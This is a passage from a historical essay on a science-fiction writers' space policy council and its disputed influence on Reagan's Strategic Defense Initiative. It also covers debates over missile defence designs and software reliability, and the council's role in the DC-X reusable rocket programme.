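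The best argument for the Council's influence begins with the fact that at least two of the small group who worked on the passage, McFarlane and Keyworth, wrote to Pournelle at some point. They therefore knew of the Council at the time or learned of it later, but there is no evidence that either man used a Council report while preparing the passage. Westwick returned to the subject in a 2018 essay on the L5 Society and the origins of the SDI, and found "no contemporary evidence", as quoted in The Space Review, that the Council played a direct part in the change of policy. McCray had reached the same conclusion five years earlier, noting that many scholars had already studied the history of the SDI closely.

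Westwick credits other causes. New weapons such as the X-ray laser, which would use a nuclear explosion to produce destructive beams, made missile defence seem more plausible, but he thinks less spectacular advances in electronics, radar and infrared sensors mattered far more. The administration also wanted to deploy a large new missile, the MX, but could not find a way of basing it that would both survive a Soviet attack and satisfy Congress. There were doubts about the safety of missile submarines too. Meanwhile a popular movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, and America's Catholic bishops were circulating drafts of a letter that questioned the morality of deterrence. Missile defence let Reagan answer his critics without accepting the freeze.

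These pressures would have existed without the Council, but they do not fully explain why Reagan acted in March 1983. Other presidents had faced strategic deadlock and public protest without proposing to make nuclear weapons obsolete. Reagan's own convictions probably explain much of the difference. McCray mentions one possible early influence, the 1940 film *Murder in the Air*, in which Reagan played an agent protecting a ray that could disable aircraft.

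Robert Heinlein remained certain that he and his friends had prompted the speech. In February 1985 Bernard Oliver, the founding director of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, wrote to tell him that missile defence would not work, partly because decoys would always be cheaper than the means of dealing with them. Heinlein replied angrily that "endless effort by a mere handful of us" had brought the matter to Reagan's attention and resulted in the speech. McCray takes the "handful" to be the Council, though Heinlein had also contributed prefatory material to an edition of Graham's book *High Frontier* and may have had both groups in mind. Heinlein's reply is good evidence of what he believed but not of what happened in the White House, since he did not claim to have seen Reagan read or use anything.

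John McCarthy did not make a similar claim in his notes for a debate on the SDI, SAILDART's *sdi debate* (1987). Under the heading "my history" he listed the 1970 argument over anti-ballistic missiles, a request from Jastrow and the names of three people, but not the Council. The notes are brief and he may have left it out, but a member who thought the Council had helped to start the programme would have had good reason to mention it.

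Westwick makes a more modest claim for the space movement, counting the L5 Society among the groups that "prepared the ground" for the SDI by arguing in public for defences in space, beginning with Keith Henson's article in 1976. Some of its people also took part in the later debate. Wood promoted the X-ray laser, and Graham hired staff from the society, who brought political experience and mailing lists. Westwick also sees a similar attitude in the two groups, because the society's members wanted giant settlements immediately and the SDI's supporters wanted to go straight to weapons in space without first building conventional defences on the ground.

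This claim is more plausible than Heinlein's, but harder to test. The society was small, and Wood's influence owed more to Livermore and Teller than to L5. Drawing on a study from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, Reed (2024) argues more broadly in *The view from outer space* that science fiction shaped how Americans imagined politics during the Cold War. If Reed is right, ideas like the Council's would have seemed less strange to officials in 1983. But such a general influence would have come from hundreds of books and films, and the Council's share would be very small.

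### The argument over military money

In 1999 the novelist Norman Spinrad revived the dispute. He accepted that Pournelle and the Council had influenced Reagan, but argued that their real aim was to get people into space. The Pentagon had far more money than NASA. If they could persuade it to build a missile defence in orbit, it would have to pay for the rockets and other technology that settlers needed, whether or not the defence ever worked. Westwick calls this the old "coat-tails" argument, which Henson had made in the 1970s.

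According to Academic.ru's *Jerry Pournelle*, Pournelle rejected Spinrad's account, replying that the Council had written parts of the 1983 speech but not all of it, and that its purpose had been to win the Cold War, not to promote space travel. The same page dates Spinrad's article to 1997 and reports that Spinrad credited Pournelle with the SDI portion of a State of the Union address. Reagan announced the programme in a separate speech, so someone had probably confused Pournelle's claims about 1983 and 1984.

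Pournelle's earlier remarks give Spinrad some support. In a February 1985 news story, preserved in McCarthy's files and reproduced by SAILDART (1985), he said that the military's historic role was to build roads to new frontiers and protect the early settlers, and that the military was now one of the best ways to get into space because "this is the deepest pocket". He then said "But I support SDI" and gave another reason, so he seems to have seen the money as a benefit of the programme but not his only reason for backing it. The story also quotes fellow science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who called the plans for a space shield "technological obscenities" and wanted joint missions with the Soviet Union instead.

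Pournelle's earlier work on missiles and Soviet strategy makes it unlikely that his concern about defence was a pretence. Westwick notes that he was an avowed anti-communist who may have sincerely believed in the SDI while also hoping that it would open up space. The Council's first report also weakens Spinrad's argument. It asked for $105 million for NASA and nothing for weapons, an unlikely first request if the members already planned to use the defence budget to pay for space settlement. The SDI did later help advance reusable rockets and inflatable spacecraft, as Spinrad's argument would predict, but the Pentagon had its own reasons for wanting cheaper and lighter equipment in orbit.

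## Missile defence campaigning and the turn to cheaper rockets, 1983–1997

Reagan's speech of March 1983 set the goal of missile defence but did not specify a weapon, and the Council's experts disagreed about which one to build. According to Michaud's *Reaching for the High Frontier*, the competing approaches were those of Maxwell Hunter, a Lockheed engineer; Daniel Graham, the retired general who ran High Frontier; and Lowell Wood of the Livermore laboratory. The members met in August to settle their differences and draft a response. *Space and Assured Survival*, their report, called Reagan's proposal "morally correct, technologically feasible, and economically desirable".

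The Council had backed missile defence before Reagan did. The version of its first report that the L5 Society published in 1981 had a section on beam weapons, as well as the cautious sentence about what they "may develop" into. There the members predicted that a major war late in the century would probably end in "total and quite bloodless triumph by the nation owning the space laser system". Pournelle therefore had some basis for later saying that the Council's early reports recommended strategic defence.

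### Lasers, interceptors and nuclear explosions

The rival planners shared an interest in boost-phase interception, destroying a missile in the first minutes of flight, while its engines burn and before it releases its warheads. The exhaust makes the missile easy to see, and one hit destroys every warhead on board. But the defender has only a few minutes and needs weapons within range of the launch site. Satellites in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most would be out of range at any given moment, and the defender would have to launch a great many.

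Hunter wanted battle stations armed with high-energy lasers. He had helped design Nike-Zeus, an early American anti-missile system, and began thinking about defence from space in 1967. In a paper he circulated privately in 1978, he argued that lasers were spreading and launches would soon be cheap, and that together they could stop even a massive attack. In late 1979 he and three other industry experts, later known as the "Gang of Four", told senators that the country could put chemical lasers in orbit during the 1980s using known technology. A laser beam reaches its target almost instantly, but the stations would be heavy, and the Space Shuttle did not bring the cheap launches Hunter expected.

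Graham wanted something sooner. His satellites would carry small interceptor missiles that destroyed their targets by collision, a method the Air Force was already developing to attack satellites. Michaud counts 432 satellites in the plan. Michael Dunn, a Boeing analyst who reviewed it favourably in Reason's *Battlestar America*, wrote that each would carry 40 interceptors, which makes about 17,000 in all. High Frontier also proposed ground defences and a small crewed spacecraft.

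| Part of the High Frontier plan | Ready by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets to protect missile silos | 1985 | $5–8 billion |
| Shelters and supplies for civilians | 1985 | under $5 billion |
| First orbiting interceptors | 1988 | $13–15 billion |
| Crewed vehicle to inspect and repair satellites | 1990 | under $1 billion |
| Second orbiting system | 1994 | about $5 billion |

The highest of these figures add up to $34 billion. Dunn found the technology credible but warned that the costs and dates assumed success at every stage. He thought the crewed vehicle was the least justified part of the plan. The cheapest way to protect the silos, a barrage of unguided rockets fired at each incoming warhead, existed only as an idea. In June 1984 an Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead, showing that collision could work, but this was a single target and the programme had taken six years and $300 million.

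Wood's laboratory was working on the X-ray laser, in which a nuclear explosion would briefly turn thin rods around the bomb into lasers before destroying them. Each rod could be aimed at a different missile. The idea was the least developed of the three, and it required new nuclear weapons, although Reagan had presented the programme as a way to make such weapons obsolete.

The Council's verdict, as quoted by Michaud, endorsed Reagan's aim without favouring any of these weapons, so all three men could accept it. They could also treat their plans as layers of one defence, as Graham had already left room for lasers in his later stages. The physicist James Benford, a Council member, recalled in a letter in Physics Today's *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race* that he and others gave fellow physicists an optimistic message about the SDI in 1983 and 1984. They spoke of stopping missiles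 during boost, in mid-flight and near their targets.

James's brother Gregory wrote in 1994 that Council members had also agreed that defence was more principled and more stable than a hair-trigger threat of retaliation. That was enough for a joint statement, but it gave officials no guidance on which system to buy. By the end of the 1980s Wood was promoting Brilliant Pebbles, a swarm of small interceptors much closer to Graham's plan than to the X-ray laser.

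### The quarrel among the writers

Pournelle and the novelist Dean Ing published substantial parts of the Council's report in their book *Mutual Assured Survival* (1984). Broad (1985) reported in the *New York Times* that Reagan praised them for addressing threats to peace and security "with verve and vision". Reagan had already announced his policy, so the praise shows only that he welcomed their support. Dunn had already used the slogan "assured survival" for Graham's strategy in his review, where he complained that the administration was ignoring the general's proposals.

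Missile defence divided the L5 Society, the Council's sponsor. At the society's convention in April 1984, Pournelle and Keith Henson asked it to support a defence in space. The board avoided an open split by taking no position. Isaac Asimov then resigned from the society's board of governors because it would not oppose missile defence.

Asimov thought the system would not work and was really meant to bankrupt the Soviet Union, but would bankrupt the United States as well. Broad cited estimates of up to $1 trillion for a defence in space, about thirty times the total for High Frontier. The two figures are probably for different levels of protection. Graham meant his first satellites to thin out an attack and make Soviet planners doubt that it would succeed. A shield that let almost nothing through would cost far more, so supporters could not defend a promise of such protection at High Frontier's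 price.

Asimov also questioned Pournelle's motives, saying in the Toronto Star's *Isaac Asimov* that Pournelle claimed to have helped write Reagan's speech and so was "supporting himself". But Pournelle and Stefan Possony had raised the possibility of anti-missile lasers in space in *The Strategy of Technology* more than a decade before the speech, which counts against that charge.

Frederik Pohl told Broad that most of the writers who favoured the SDI wanted to "trick the military into spending money on space" and were not cold warriors. Pohl had earlier mocked the idea in *Science Fiction Chronicle*, and Pournelle had replied that he wished Pohl would "stop talking nonsense". But Pohl also wanted a Moon base and a landing on Mars, so the two men disagreed more about who should fund space travel than about its destinations.

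Other opponents feared that weapons would take the money for exploration and that a ring of them would close space to everyone else. Pournelle, who saw the military as building roads to new frontiers, answered that navies had long used the oceans without keeping civilians off them. The comparison fits Graham's first system better than his second, which was meant to destroy hostile objects anywhere near the Earth and could have let whoever controlled it decide who else flew there.

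Pournelle also argued that people in orbit would make an attack easier to recognise. He imagined a hundred of Graham's stations, each with five or six service personnel, and said they would provide "a much less ambiguous warning system". Presumably a crew could confirm what automatic sensors had detected or report a false alarm, but they would have had only a few minutes before the missiles released their warheads. The plan also required keeping 500 to 600 people in orbit, with regular flights to feed and relieve them.

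Arthur C. Clarke wanted the two superpowers to fly to places such as Mars together. He admitted that this would involve "excruciating difficulty" and require a major change in the political climate. Reagan also supported cooperation in space, but not as an alternative to missile defence. In October 1984 he signed a congressional resolution in favour of joint space ventures and noted that the United States had proposed a simulated rescue mission. Clarke's plan might have made war less likely over many years, but it would have offered no protection if relations had broken down first.

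Gregory Benford argued in *Presidential Science Adviser*, a letter to the *Los Angeles Times* in early 1986, that a simple, cheap defence that could stop only a few missiles would still be useful against an accidental launch, or against a third party trying to start a war between the superpowers. This more limited case avoided the objection that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any shield, but gave up most of what Reagan had promised. President George H. W. Bush adopted a similar aim in January 1991, when he cut the SDI back to a system for "limited strikes", as the historian Andrew Butrica recounts in *The Spaceship that Came in From the Cold War* (2001).

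Benford was less convincing when he described the Council as an "unvested body", free of the interests that influence the Pentagon's advice. Hunter had spent years developing laser defences at Lockheed, and Wood's laboratory designed nuclear weapons.

### Whether anyone could trust the software

John McCarthy entered the debate in July 1985, after the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the SDI office on battle-management computers. The eight short essays Parnas submitted with his resignation appeared as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. According to Mohr's *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985), Parnas maintained that no one could program such a system reliably or assume it would work against a salvo of missiles. Critics added that only a nuclear war could test it fully.

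McCarthy (1985) replied in a letter dated 31 July. An official study had estimated that the SDI would need 6 to 10 million instructions. AT&T's telephone-switching program had 50 million lines and about three times as many interconnections, he wrote, and it had worked as soon as the company turned it on. He argued that programmers could test a defence system against simulated battles harsher than a real one, and could use computers to check mathematical proofs that parts of the program were correct. He added in a draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), that no principle of computer science limits how many correct lines of code people can write.

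He was right that no such principle exists, but the telephone comparison was weak. Callers do not try to defeat the exchange, and engineers knew what ordinary calls looked like. A simulated battle contains only the tricks its designers have thought of. McCarthy saw part of this problem, writing in his notes, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons. He also put AT&T's program there at about 10 million instructions, a fifth of the figure in his letter. In January 1990 a software fault spread through AT&T's long-distance switches and blocked about half its calls for nine hours.

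McCarthy makes a better argument when he writes in his notes that "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." An attacker who cannot tell how many missiles will get through may decide not to launch any. This answers Parnas only if missile defence is meant to strengthen deterrence, whereas Reagan had hoped it would replace deterrence. McCarthy made these arguments as a Stanford professor and did not mention the Council. His notes include a suggestion from the physicist Robert Jastrow but nothing from Pournelle.

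### The single-stage rocket

Every plan for weapons in orbit needed cheap and frequent launches, and in 1986 the United States was struggling to launch anything. The Shuttle *Challenger* broke up on 28 January, killing its crew of seven, and accidents with Delta, Atlas and Titan rockets followed. The Council met from 9 to 11 May and advised, "Build more rocket ships. Fly more rocket ships." Pournelle repeats this advice in Space Future's *The SSX Concept*. The members chose no design because they still hoped the government would pay for several.

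At the Council's first meeting, Gary Hudson, a member, presented Phoenix, a reusable single-stage rocket that would reach orbit without dropping any part of itself. Nobody seconded the idea. Hans Mark, the incoming deputy head of NASA, had asked the group to support the Shuttle, and Pournelle later took the blame for letting Hudson's proposal drop. Hudson tried again in 1983 and lost to members who preferred a winged spaceplane. By 1988 most of them had changed their minds, Hunter had developed similar designs at Lockheed, and almost everyone agreed on a wingless rocket that would take off and land on its tail. They called it SSX, for Space Ship Experimental.

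The rocket equation shows why they had hesitated. By Pournelle's figures, the engines must supply about 30,000 feet per second of speed: 25,000 to stay in orbit, 4,500 to make up for air resistance and gravity, and a small margin. The RL-10, a reliable hydrogen engine, had an exhaust speed of 10,615 feet per second at sea level. At that speed a rocket must weigh nearly 17 times as much at launch as when it reaches orbit, and no one knew how to build such a rocket. In a vacuum the exhaust speed rises to 14,478 feet per second and the ratio falls to about 8. The Council assumed a ratio of 10 for the whole flight.

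A ship weighing 500,000 pounds at launch would then arrive weighing 50,000, of which 45,000 would be the ship itself and 5,000 its payload. If the structure turned out 11% too heavy, or the average exhaust speed between 4% and 5% too low, the ship could carry no payload. Calculations could not settle differences this small, so the members wanted to build two experimental ships and fly them in short hops, then higher and farther, as test pilots had done with the X-series aircraft.

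They expected the savings to come from smaller ground crews. Pournelle counted about 120 employees for each aircraft at a typical airline, and 20,000 for the four Shuttles. At $125,000 each, the Shuttle staff cost $2.5 billion a year even if nothing flew. He thought the SSX could manage with about 50 technical staff per ship. *Access to Space* (Ransom and Pournelle, 1991) multiplied the price of the fuel by five, doubled the result to be safe, and arrived at $1 million a flight, or $100 per pound in orbit. This estimate assumed that crews could maintain a spaceship much as they maintain an airliner, which nobody had yet shown.

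His estimates for developing the ship ranged even more widely. He guaranteed it for $2 billion if the government let him take a small team into the desert, expected it to cost about $20 billion under normal procurement rules, and thought a private company might do it for $200 million. Because the ship was the same in each case, the hundredfold difference reflected his opinion of government management more than the engineering.

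### Quayle and the DC-X

Graham promised his support at a Council meeting in early December 1988 and used his political contacts to arrange a meeting with Dan Quayle, the new vice-president, who was to head the National Space Council. Graham, Hunter and Pournelle met him at the White House on 15 February 1989. According to Butrica, they persuaded Quayle to start a programme, but in 1991 Pournelle said only that they had helped to convince Quayle that the idea deserved an independent evaluation.

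The proposal passed that review, and the SDI office took it on. A Space Review article on Butrica's later book, *Single Stage to Orbit*, attributes the choice less to any need to launch weapons than to the office's reputation for little bureaucracy. In August 1990 the office hired four companies to study designs. A year later it gave one of them, McDonnell Douglas, $58.9 million to build and fly the DC-X, a one-third-scale test vehicle that could not reach orbit. A full-size ship with a crew was to follow.

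McDonnell Douglas built much of the DC-X from existing parts, including valves from old Thor missiles and hinges from hardware stores. It first flew in 1993. Three people ran the launches from a trailer in New Mexico, including the former astronaut Pete Conrad, who had attended Council meetings. The money ran out in January 1994, and flights resumed only after NASA helped. That June the crew flew the vehicle twice within a week, and in June 1996, when the programme was under NASA, they flew it twice within 26 hours. On 31 July 1996 it climbed to 1,250 metres and came down normally, but one of its four legs failed to open, and it fell over and exploded.

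These flights supported the Council's claim that a small crew could quickly prepare a rocket to fly again. They did not test the claim about weight, because a vehicle that climbs a kilometre or so can be far heavier than one that must reach orbit. Testing that claim required the full-size ship, which Congress cancelled.

The evidence that the Council influenced the DC-X is much stronger than the evidence that it influenced the SDI. Butrica, whom NASA appointed as official historian of a later rocket project, traces the DC-X programme to Hunter, Graham and Pournelle rather than to the Pentagon or the aerospace companies. He describes a dated meeting with a named official, and the programme that followed used the vehicle and management style the three men had requested. No one has found a comparable meeting between the Council and the people who drafted Reagan's speech.

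Butrica relied partly on the memories of people with a stake in the story, and he admits that accounts of the December meeting differ. He also writes that Reagan's advisers had sought Pournelle's help in 1980, which fits poorly with Pournelle's own letter of that November. Reviewers who credit the three men were summarising Butrica's book, so their reviews are not independent evidence.

The Council's contribution is hard to separate from Hunter's and Graham's. Hunter supplied the design, which he had promoted at Lockheed for years, and Graham had the access. At a Council meeting, other engineers examined the idea and agreed to back it. Hunter and Graham might have joined forces anyway, but a recommendation from a group that had twice passed over the same kind of rocket probably strengthened their case.

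### The last meetings and SIGMA

In the 1990s the Council concentrated on cheap access to space and on laws that would let private companies provide it. Members met at Pournelle's house, at a 1993 conference in Berkeley and near the DC-X test site. The last known meeting was on 10 August 1997.

By then Pournelle also belonged to SIGMA, a group of science-fiction writers who had offered their services to the government since the early 1990s. In the late 1990s they met government scientists to discuss what the world might look like after nuclear weapons. In 2007 the Department of Homeland Security invited Pournelle, Larry Niven, Greg Bear, Arlan Andrews and Sage Walker to a conference to suggest ideas about terrorism. According to the entertainment news site downthetubes, SIGMA required its members to have a technical doctorate, though Niven was a member with a bachelor's degree in mathematics.

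The Council had chosen its own subjects, brought in engineers and officers as well as novelists, and pressed its agreed recommendations on the White House. SIGMA's writers went where an agency asked and offered it unusual ideas. Andrews said the officials needed "people to think of crazy ideas", and Pournelle described the group as "well-qualified nuts".
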